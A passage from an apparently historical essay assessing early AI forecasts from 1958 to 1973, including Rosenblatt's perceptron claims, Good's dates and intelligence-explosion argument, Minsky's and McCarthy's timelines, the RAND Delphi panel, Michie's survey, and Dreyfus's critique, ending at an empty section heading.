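The book therefore did not start the decline, although Minsky's earlier arguments may have contributed to it. He had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961 and debated Rosenblatt at conferences. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had written the book partly because they thought neural networks were wasting research money. Olazaran calls the book the "last push", which fits the dates. The book probably did more to prolong the decline than to start it, because many readers took its theorems about one trainable layer to apply to neural networks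 in general. In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters benefited from it.

Olazaran places too much weight on power and rhetoric, since Widrow's failures were technical. The interviews Olazaran conducted in the United States in 1989 also require caution, because neural networks were back in fashion by then and their early supporters had good reason to remember the critics as unfair.

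### The 1958 list

The first Times report said the Navy expected to take about a year and spend $100,000 to finish a perceptron that could read and write. That forecast failed, because the Mark 1 could learn to sort images into classes but could not read text or write. The predictions about later perceptrons gave no date, so coming true late would not make them wrong. The dates below are approximate, and the first machines to do what was predicted often used other methods.

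| Prediction | Approximate date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise people | 2014 | Facebook's DeepFace network nearly matched people at comparing faces in photographs |
| Read print and handwriting | 1970s for print, 1990s for handwritten digits | Print readers mostly used other methods; freely written text took longer |
| Obey spoken commands | 2011 | Phone assistants came into wide use |
| Translate speech | Mid-2010s | Rough translation of conversations, with a delay; quality improved later |
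| See | 2012 | AlexNet, if "see" means naming objects in photographs |
| Write | 2020 to 2022 | Language models produced fluent essays |
| Talk | 2023 | Language models held open-ended spoken conversations |
| Walk | 1973, or 1996 for a smoother gait | Japanese robots with hand-designed controls; neural networks learned to control walking robots around 2020 |
| Reproduce itself | Not yet | A robot assembled a copy of itself from ready-made cubes in 2005, but no machine makes all its own parts |
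| Be conscious | Undecided | There is no agreed test |

Rosenblatt thought speech translation was one difficult step beyond what the perceptron could already reach. Getting there took more than fifty years and several inventions, including a way to train networks with many layers. He was also wrong to expect that a conventional computer might have to handle grammar and syntax, because later networks learned both from examples.

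### What was missing in 1960

The mathematics was the smallest obstacle, since backpropagation needs only centuries-old calculus and engineers were already using related methods around 1960 to plan the paths of aircraft and rockets. A bigger obstacle was that Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output the same and didn't show which way to adjust the weight.

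Even with the right method, he could not have built anything like AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, mostly collected from the internet. The Mark 1 had 512 weights for each response unit, and Olazaran notes that even a few thousand motor-driven weights would have made the machine impractically large. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At about 12,000 operations a second, the IBM 704 would have needed more than a million years.

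Rosenblatt deserves credit for arguing that a machine could learn to recognise things by adjusting connections between simple units, without anyone writing rules for it. He kept working on this after most of his colleagues had given up, and died in a boating accident in 1971, fifteen years before backpropagation became widely known. But he does not deserve credit for his reasons for expecting success soon. In 1958 he called the perceptron the first economical system of its kind and claimed that an "amazingly small number of units" was enough for highly sophisticated activity. The networks that eventually recognised faces and translated speech needed millions of weights or more.

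## Dates given for human-level machines, 1959 to 1973

Between 1959 and 1973, several well-known researchers gave dates for a machine with the general abilities of a person, which neither Rosenblatt nor the Navy had done. Others collected estimates from groups of experts. Researchers now call such a machine human-level AI, meaning that it can do about the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can. Each forecaster at the time described it differently, and some descriptions were much more demanding than others.

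### Good's dates

The British mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Turing to break German ciphers during the Second World War. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That means about 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, by 2059, which Good considered "odds on", or more likely than not.

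In 1962 Good gave the date as 1978, with no range. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

In 1962 Good argued that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine like a baby would then cost many times more but need no fundamentally new idea, and one like the baby Isaac Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor.

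How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Good remarked that his lizard would be unable to play draughts. Samuel's program could already play draughts, but it could not see, move or find food as a lizard can. This pattern continued, and by 2026 programs could write essays and prove theorems while robots still had trouble with movements that are easy for small animals.

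In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave a new date of 1994, give or take ten years.

| Year of forecast | Machine | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
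| 1962 | A machine able to design its own successor | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, with a range from 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's date moved sixteen years later. Part of this shift may come from the change in definition, since a useful artificial brain does not have to surpass every human being at everything. But Good probably also noticed that progress was slower than he had expected, which is a good reason to change the date. His revised date, 1994, lies outside his first range, which shows that the range was too narrow. His later range was also too narrow. No machine came close to meeting his definition by 2004, so the forecasts of 1962, 1965 and 1970 all failed.

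### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument about what would happen after the first such machine has long outlasted his dates. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could improve on its own design. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Good wrote in 1959 that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

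The first part of the argument follows from Good's definition, and a designer better than any person could plausibly improve on a human design at least once. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly further improvements become harder. Suppose the first machine needs four years to design and build its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the times are 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, and the total never reaches eight years. If each takes twice as long, the times are 4, 8 and 16 years, and progress slows down. Good assumed something like the first case but had no evidence for it. Besides a design, new machines also need factories, materials and testing.

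Good's argument describes what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, but it contains no date for building one. The failure of his dates therefore does not count against the argument, and accepting it is no reason to expect the first machine soon.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, wrote that he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machines that solve intellectual problems, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed that Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but that does not make his statement false, because he wrote only that machines "may" surpass people.

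Minsky also argued for optimism in a panel discussion that year with John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later led the ALPAC committee. When Pierce described the limits of existing programs, McCarthy objected that his picture was static and "almost completely false". Minsky added that even the IBM 704, with a larger memory, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. He was more confident that a well-programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too.

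Minsky had not set a deadline for any of his bets, and Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky's suggestion about general intelligence looks very unlikely in hindsight, since even with unlimited memory an IBM 704 would need more than a year to produce one word with Llama 3.1 405B.

Six years later Minsky did give a timescale. On the second page of his 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, he described the mechanisation of intellectual processes as a new technological revolution. He wrote that it had begun with machines that played games or learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. He predicted that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

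Writers who quote Minsky's forecast often leave out the part about compartments of intellect, which explains what he meant by "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could hold an open-ended conversation, translate an ordinary book well or understand a short story as a child can. The forecast failed because most compartments of intellect were still beyond machines. Minsky did not hedge the forecast, writing that he was "convinced".

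### The *Life* magazine quotation

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published a much more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky. In "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers.

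Darrach wrote that he had checked this prediction with other AI researchers. By his account, many of them found the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years, but all agreed that the machine would come. He also mentioned engineers who dismissed talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla".

Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, that report a written denial soon after the article appeared, and a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office but had never seen it operate. The laboratory was changing its computer system during the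 visit and could not demonstrate anything.

In the article, Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, laying planks across crevices, but according to Crevier it could barely move along a straight corridor.

These mistakes show that Darrach was careless and exaggerated, but they do not prove that he invented this quotation. Minsky's denial is stronger evidence, because he made it when the article came out, before anyone could know that the forecast would fail. He may still have been denying a casual remark that embarrassed him. Nobody seems to have found a copy of his rebuttal, which might show what he objected to.

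Minsky later recalled that he had really thought at the time that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". This recollection is also doubtful, because the earliest article Muehlhauser found in which Minsky endorsed such a range dates from 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had been convinced that a generation would be enough. The 1967 forecast is the best evidence of what he believed around 1970, because he wrote and published it himself. It is much longer than the forecast in *Life* and much more definite than the range he remembered.

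Darrach is the only source for both the quotation and the fifteen-year figure, so they should not count as Minsky's forecast or his colleagues' general opinion, respectively. The article is good evidence only of what a popular magazine published about AI in 1970.

### McCarthy's "five to 500 years"

Minsky attributed his range to John McCarthy, and the earliest version Muehlhauser could find is from 1977. McCarthy said further progress would need conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and believed it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 a journalist reported that McCarthy had given the same range for domestic robots, and by 1981 Minsky was quoting it as four to 400 years.

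Taken literally, McCarthy's forecast covers 1982 to 2477. It is almost useless for planning, because only building the machine before 1982 could have proved it wrong before 2477. But it was an honest description of the problem as he saw it. Unlike the time needed for a known piece of engineering, the arrival of an idea that the field still lacks can't be estimated. The longest time in McCarthy's range was a hundred times the shortest, compared with little more than twice in Good's range of 1959.

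Earlier evidence would be needed to show that McCarthy was this cautious in the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

### The Air Force estimate in Licklider's paper

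In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers should work as partners, with people setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work in between. To show that this partnership was worth developing, he cited a group studying the Air Force's future research problems. The group estimated that "it would be 1980 before" machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance.

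The estimate was not Licklider's own, and it concerned military problems, not everything an adult can do. It seems to give 1980 as the earliest likely date for machines to solve such problems alone, rather than promise them by then. If so, it was correct, since computers in 1980 guided missiles and tracked aircraft but did little military thinking without people.

Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history in any case, so his advice did not depend on the date. His five-year estimate was only slightly optimistic. By the late 1960s, researchers could edit text, write programs and search files at a screen or terminal, with the computer responding directly.

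### The RAND panel of 1964

Minsky, McCarthy and Good each gave their own forecasts. Gordon and Helmer tried to collect forecasts more systematically at the RAND Corporation, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They used a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The participants did not meet, so a persuasive speaker or a famous colleague could not sway a discussion.

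Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven consulted for it. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and 12 economists, as well as the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. One of the six panels dealt with automation. Most of its members were not AI researchers, and the field was still very small.

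In the first round the panel suggested possible developments. In the second, each member divided 100 percentage points among future periods to show when a development was likely to happen. Gordon and Helmer calculated the year in which each member's cumulative total reached 50 per cent, then took the panel's median. In the remaining two rounds they reported the majority's view, asked dissenters for their reasons and passed these on. A median date of 1990 therefore means that the typical member thought the development had an even chance of happening by 1990, not that the panel was confident it would.

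The item closest to human-level AI changed considerably during the study. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the "most significant intelligence on earth". Opinions were so divided that the upper quartile was "never", meaning that at least a quarter of the answers gave no date. The science panel considered the same development and agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever.

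For the automation panel's third round, Gordon and Helmer substituted a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". They later explained that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median answer in the third round was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth round, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

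Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. But the new question was also much easier, because a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence anywhere. The respondents also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 15 questionnaires in the third round and 19 in the fourth. Over the whole study, 42 per cent of its members answered only once and 15 per cent answered all four times. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore have come from newcomers rather than from members who changed their minds.

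For some questions Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which a development was 90 per cent likely. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year with an even chance. If the same ratio applied to the IQ machine, the typical member would have been 90 per cent confident that it would exist by about 2011.

### How the RAND forecasts turned out

In 1964, Gordon and Helmer wrote short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000, using the forecasts they considered most significant. They made this selection without knowing the results, whereas someone checking the full list later could make the panel look brilliant or foolish by choosing the right items. Seven of the claims in these descriptions concern automation, and the rest are remarks about farming and weapons.

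Most of the panel's median dates appear only as peaks on a graph. But the list is in order of median date, so the printed dates of neighbouring items set limits for the rest.

| Claim | Due | Panel's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated teaching machines in general use | 1984 | 1974–1979 | Failed: programs that adapted questions to a pupil's answers existed, but became common in schools only decades later |
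| Automated libraries that find and copy relevant material | 1984 | 1974–1979 | Largely true: paying users, especially lawyers, could search and print documents by computer from the 1970s |
| Automatic translators that improve world communication | 1984 | 1974–1979 | Failed: free statistical translation reached large numbers of people after 2006 |
| Automation of many services and some management decisions | 1984 | 1979 for the decisions | True, but "some" makes the claim easy: computers already issued cash and reordered stock |
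| Many menial robot services | 2000 | 1979–1990 | Failed: robot vacuum cleaners spread after 2002, and general household robots were still not in wide use in 2026 |
| Sophisticated machines with high IQs | 2000 | 1990 | Failed: the first plausible result came in 2023 |
| A universal language that develops through automated communication | 2000 | 1990–2000 | Failed: automatic translation has made such a language less necessary |

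Two of the seven claims came true on time. Both describe work that a computer can do by storing records and following fixed rules. The claims about tasks that need general understanding of language or skilled movement in ordinary surroundings came true decades late or not at all.

The IQ forecast is hard to check. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, but ChatGPT could not take the parts that use pictures. The test's publishers calculated its scores from people's answers, and ChatGPT's training text may have included similar questions. But the panel had agreed to judge the machine only by its answers, so 2023 is a reasonable date for the verbal half of the criterion. That is 33 years later than the median forecast and well outside the middle half of the forecasts.

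Gordon and Helmer were not consistent about household robots. The panel's item covered "household slaves", refuse collection and sewer inspection, and its median date was before 1990. Yet household robots also appear in their description of 2100, among developments they considered conceivable but did not predict. The item combined jobs of very different difficulty. A remote-controlled camera could have satisfied the sewer inspection part long before any machine could tidy a kitchen.

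RAND published a more favorable assessment over fifty years later. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counted automated translators among the forecasts that came true, but did not compare their arrival with the panel's dates. That standard is lenient, since almost any useful machine arrives eventually. Bauman also noted that the population panel had underestimated growth. It expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. Long-range forecasts were unreliable even on a subject with good statistics, so enthusiasm for computers does not explain all the errors about automation.

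The RAND items are difficult to grade partly because many do not distinguish between a working machine and one in common use. Common use can come decades later. A German research van drove itself on an empty motorway in the 1980s, but members of the public could not order a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. A forecast of "automobile autopilots" by 2000 could therefore count as correct if a working machine was enough, but not if the machine had to be in common use.

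### Michie's survey and the famous dates

The earliest known survey of computer scientists about human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, collected answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked when there would be computing systems with "intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser takes the results from *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). They add up to 101 per cent because of rounding:

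| Expected time | Period | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years. If the answers in that group were spread evenly over the 30-year range, the median date was about 2013. Michie apparently did not ask how confident people were, so someone who thought 1990 slightly more likely than any other date counts the same as someone who was certain of it.

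No computer had the general intelligence of an adult by 1992 or by the end of 2022, so the first two groups, with 59 per cent of the answers, were too early. The remaining 42 per cent were right that it would take more than fifty years. This does not make them accurate forecasters, because their answer had no upper limit and some may have expected to wait for centuries.

The famous individual forecasts put human-level machines within the survey's earliest period, which ended in 1992, or a few years after it. Simon's forecast of 1960 was for about 1980, Minsky expected them within a generation, which ended in the 1990s, and Good's revised date was 1994. The largest group in Michie's survey did not expect human-level machines for at least fifty years, so these forecasts alone would give the wrong impression that AI researchers generally expected them before the end of the century.

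The comparison is not quite fair to the individuals, because Michie asked his question in 1972, after several disappointments, and some of his respondents might have given earlier dates in 1962. The RAND panel was closer in time to most of the famous forecasts, and its forecast for the IQ machine was hardly more cautious than Good's. The panel's range was narrow partly because of the method. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its former width, as participants saw what the others thought. Such agreement is not evidence of accuracy, and for the IQ machine the range narrowed enough to exclude 2023.

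Published forecasts are also a biased sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers don't estimate when machines would reach human level. Of the 65 forecasts in a collection he examined, only five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, for example, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all, but he gave no year.

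## Hubert Dreyfus and the claim that AI was near its limit

While Good and Minsky were giving dates for machines with human abilities, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not advance much further. Dreyfus taught at MIT, and his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. According to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to recruit Hubert as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI research. He gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued a paper based on it in December 1965.

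*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI research to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus thought that early results had misled AI researchers in the same way, and that their continued optimism bordered on "self-delusion".

### Early success, then difficulty

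Dreyfus reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". By his own account, pattern recognition had no simple early successes, so this description fits only three of the four fields.

Dreyfus's clearest example was Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved school theorems in 1959. The next year Gelernter wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They had not done so by 1963. In chess, the only improvement Dreyfus could find in nine years was that programs now played on a full board instead of a six-by-six one, and they still played badly. He measured these results against the researchers' own expectations, which was a fair standard.

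Two of those researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that after a first success only more of the same work remains. In a 2012 article he credited the name to Bar-Hillel, who had argued in 1966 that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it to do the same thing well.

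Pointing out the fallacy shows only that early success does not guarantee reaching the goal. The goal may still be within reach, because a difficult project can have early success and a long delay before it succeeds. To argue for a limit, Dreyfus needed a reason why programs would stay stuck, and he looked for it in how people think.

### Three human abilities

The first ability was what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, an awareness of things at the margin of attention. His example was a chess player who thought aloud for Newell and Simon. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player was drawn to the rook by taking in the whole board without attending to each part, rather than by checking every piece in turn. He asked why a player who had found the rook by a fast unconscious search would then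 switch to a slow conscious one.

People can also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised a planning method for logic puzzles with twelve rules. They classed eight rules as essential, such as the one that turns "P or P" into "P", and four as inessential, such as the one that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". Their method first solved a simplified puzzle in which the order of the symbols didn't matter, then used the solution as a plan for the full puzzle. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had made this distinction themselves before the program started.

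The third ability Dreyfus described was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Listeners make the meaning only as exact as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to remove all the ambiguity first. He used Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen as part of his evidence.

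### Hand-written rules and digital computers

Dreyfus claimed that programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts could not match these abilities. He also made a wider claim, easily confused with the first, that no digital computer could match them by any practical method. He wrote that major advances in the difficult areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing model for such a computer was the human brain.

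Dreyfus gave three arguments for a limit. First, a machine could never finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it ignored some, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. A horse may lose a race, for example, because it is allergic to goldenrod or because its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Second, a program for deciding what is essential would need another program to guide it, which would need a third, and so on without end. Third, each word in a text helps to fix the meaning of the others, so a machine that had to settle every meaning exactly would reason in a circle.

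Dreyfus allowed one exception. The brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the right equations. But nobody knew the equations, and he expected solving them to take too long to be practical.

He was less consistent about where the limit lay. Halfway through the report he wrote that it "may be near" and that only experiments could show how far programs might still go. By the conclusion, current difficulties suggested that it "is near". He also sorted intelligent activities into four areas, which make his forecast easier to check:

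| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His view of digital computers | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable | Programs already did this in 1965 |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Suitable | In 2007 researchers used computers to prove that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult mathematics | Suitable "to a small extent" | Programs beat the chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016 |
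| Non-formal | Riddles, natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Neural networks made rapid progress with images from 2012 and with open-ended language in the 2020s |

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could eventually do in the last two areas. But most of the achievements in the table came in the order he would have expected from his ranking of the areas, and the difficult ones took more than thirty years. For planning research in the ten years after 1965, his report would have been a better guide than Simon's forecasts.

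### Chess and the game against Mac Hack

The sentence that caused Dreyfus the most trouble begins, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and ends with a reminder that a computer was due to win the world title in two years. In the first half Dreyfus judges the progress of chess programs as of 1965, and in the second he mocks Simon's deadline. He does not claim in either half that a program will never play well.

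Elsewhere in the report, Dreyfus did make claims about the future of chess programs. He argued that a program using rules of thumb to discard moves will sometimes discard the winning one, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He called this only a practical objection, since a computer could in principle calculate every possible game. He also argued that more refined programs would get caught in a loop, because to judge whether a piece is in danger, a program must consider other features of the position, and some of those depend on which pieces are in danger.

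In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against the chess program Mac Hack at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his words "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, because it described earlier programs and the newsletter had treated it as a forecast about later ones. One game against a weak player also could not show that programs would ever beat masters.

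The defeat did count against his claim that the limit was near. Within two years of his report, a program on an ordinary digital computer could beat many amateurs at chess, and it chose its moves using rules of thumb, which he distrusted. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 also refuted the practical objection.

One of Dreyfus's suggestions about chess held up. He thought a player who picked the promising areas himself and left the calculation to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in some tournaments in the following decade, teams of people and programs beat programs playing alone.

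### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that AI has some limit, that it had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert said that Dreyfus's arguments concerned him more than the conclusions, which his "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed just as firmly.

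Papert replied to the horse race example that people also ignore facts that turn out to be decisive, so Dreyfus had shown only that a machine cannot be infallible, and nobody needed it to be. He answered the argument about the circle with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found without the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1.

Papert also checked Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", and had used this to explain why checkers suited computers and chess did not. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Twenty moves then give 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, possible sequences, and a computer examining a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Checkers programs, like chess programs, therefore had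 to leave out most of the possibilities, and the two games differed only in degree.

In hindsight, Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade" without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert was also right that Dreyfus had treated Simon unfairly. Dreyfus accused Simon and his colleagues of keeping quiet about their difficulties with chess, even though he quoted a 1963 paper in which they called the existing programs mediocre.

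Papert's judgement of the field was less reliable. He declared, "There is no stagnation", and cited a program that solved algebra problems stated in English and another that separated the blocks in a line drawing. Both were the kind of first step Dreyfus had warned about, because they worked only on narrow, carefully chosen material. Papert also called people "extremists" for expecting intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. But the neural networks that later succeeded start with random weights and organise themselves by learning.

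### The editions of 1972 and 1992

Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He traced the researchers' optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind applies rules to separate pieces of information, that people can write down all knowledge in formal terms, and that the world consists of independent facts. He kept the four areas of activity and the claim that the limit was near. He also argued at length that intelligence might require a body, an idea he had mentioned in a footnote in 1965 but declined to defend.

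MIT Press reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Dreyfus left the text largely unchanged and added an introduction in which he called the book "a view of a bygone period of history", because he thought symbolic AI had failed. He took neural networks more seriously. In 1988, he and his brother had contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning, and had clearly preferred the second. But Hubert doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body.

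Researchers ran most of these networks on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus's interest in them was hard to reconcile with his wider claim of 1965. By 1992 he expected machines to fall short mainly because they lacked human bodies and needs, not because they were digital. Readers therefore can't use the new edition to reinterpret his original forecast.

### What large language models show

People who think that language models vindicate Dreyfus can point to how the models work. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and every layer of the network adjusts each list according to the words that came before. "Pen" ends up with different numbers after "toy box" than after "ink", and nobody has to write rules for what "near" means. Dreyfus had called for research on machines capable of "global and indeterminate forms of information processing", which is a fair description of a large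 neural network.

People who think that language models refute Dreyfus can point out that the models run on digital hardware. A digital chip makes each adjustment by adding and multiplying numbers with a fixed number of bits. The exception he allowed for simulating the brain does not cover this, because a language model uses a much simpler network and does not solve the equations of the brain's physics and chemistry.

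Dreyfus's narrower claim, about hand-written rules, has held up well, since decades of work on such rules did not produce a program that could handle ordinary language. But his critics were right to reject his wider claim that AI was near its limit. The supposed circle of meanings was not an obstacle, because a neural network can compute all its lists of numbers step by step without first fixing the exact meaning of any word.

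Later systems also provide a test of two of the three abilities. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose chess moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. This looks very much like noticing the undefended rook at a glance, though the network had learned from positions that a conventional chess program had evaluated by searching ahead.

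Telling the essential from the accidental has been harder for machines. In the same year, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some language models subtracted the five small kiwis, and the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by about 65 per cent. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost much less accuracy, so the weakness was not a fixed limit of digital machines.

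### Two later assessments

Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's work "very prescient" and thought it might have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic. In the online version, *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh went further and wrote that he was often "right for the right reasons", especially about ambiguity and how differently people and computers work. They criticised him for pushing his predictions to extremes, noting that programs could by then beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

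The three authors nevertheless thought that people in 1965 would have been justified in finding the report implausible, because Dreyfus had no training in AI and was contradicting the people who did. Muehlhauser considered the report the most substantive critique of AI's early years and guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time. The two assessments differ mainly in how much weight they give to expertise. Gelernter's missed deadline and the poor chess results were in print, so a reader in 1965 did not have to trust Dreyfus's credentials.

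Dreyfus deserves little credit for pessimism alone, and more for saying which tasks would be difficult and why. Some readers of the case study objected that he was a stopped clock. Someone who always predicts failure can often be right, at least for a while, just as a program that always names the same class is right 75 per cent of the time if three-quarters of the items belong to that class. But always predicting failure would not have allowed Dreyfus to rank tasks by difficulty.

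### Shannon and Pierce

Claude Shannon shared some of Dreyfus's doubts but stated them more cautiously. In a 1961 discussion, Shannon said that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities, rather than sequential operations on ten-digit numbers". Dreyfus quoted the discussion to support his view that digital computers could not do these tasks. But Shannon had said only that a different type of computer might be needed, and he was asking whether people could design one.

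His description was partly right. The chips that run today's neural networks carry out thousands of operations at once, often on numbers with only three or four significant digits, and a trained network responds to vague similarities. But the chips are still digital, so the change in design was less radical than his words suggest.

John Pierce, who gave the lecture that Shannon was discussing, wanted people and computers to work together, each doing what they did best. He had doubts about particular tasks and about the technology of the time. In 1969 he wrote that general-purpose speech recognition seemed far away, and it took more than forty years to come into wide use. Neither Pierce nor Shannon claimed to have found a permanent limit, which is why their statements have needed less correction than Dreyfus's.

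### Arguments from Gödel's theorem

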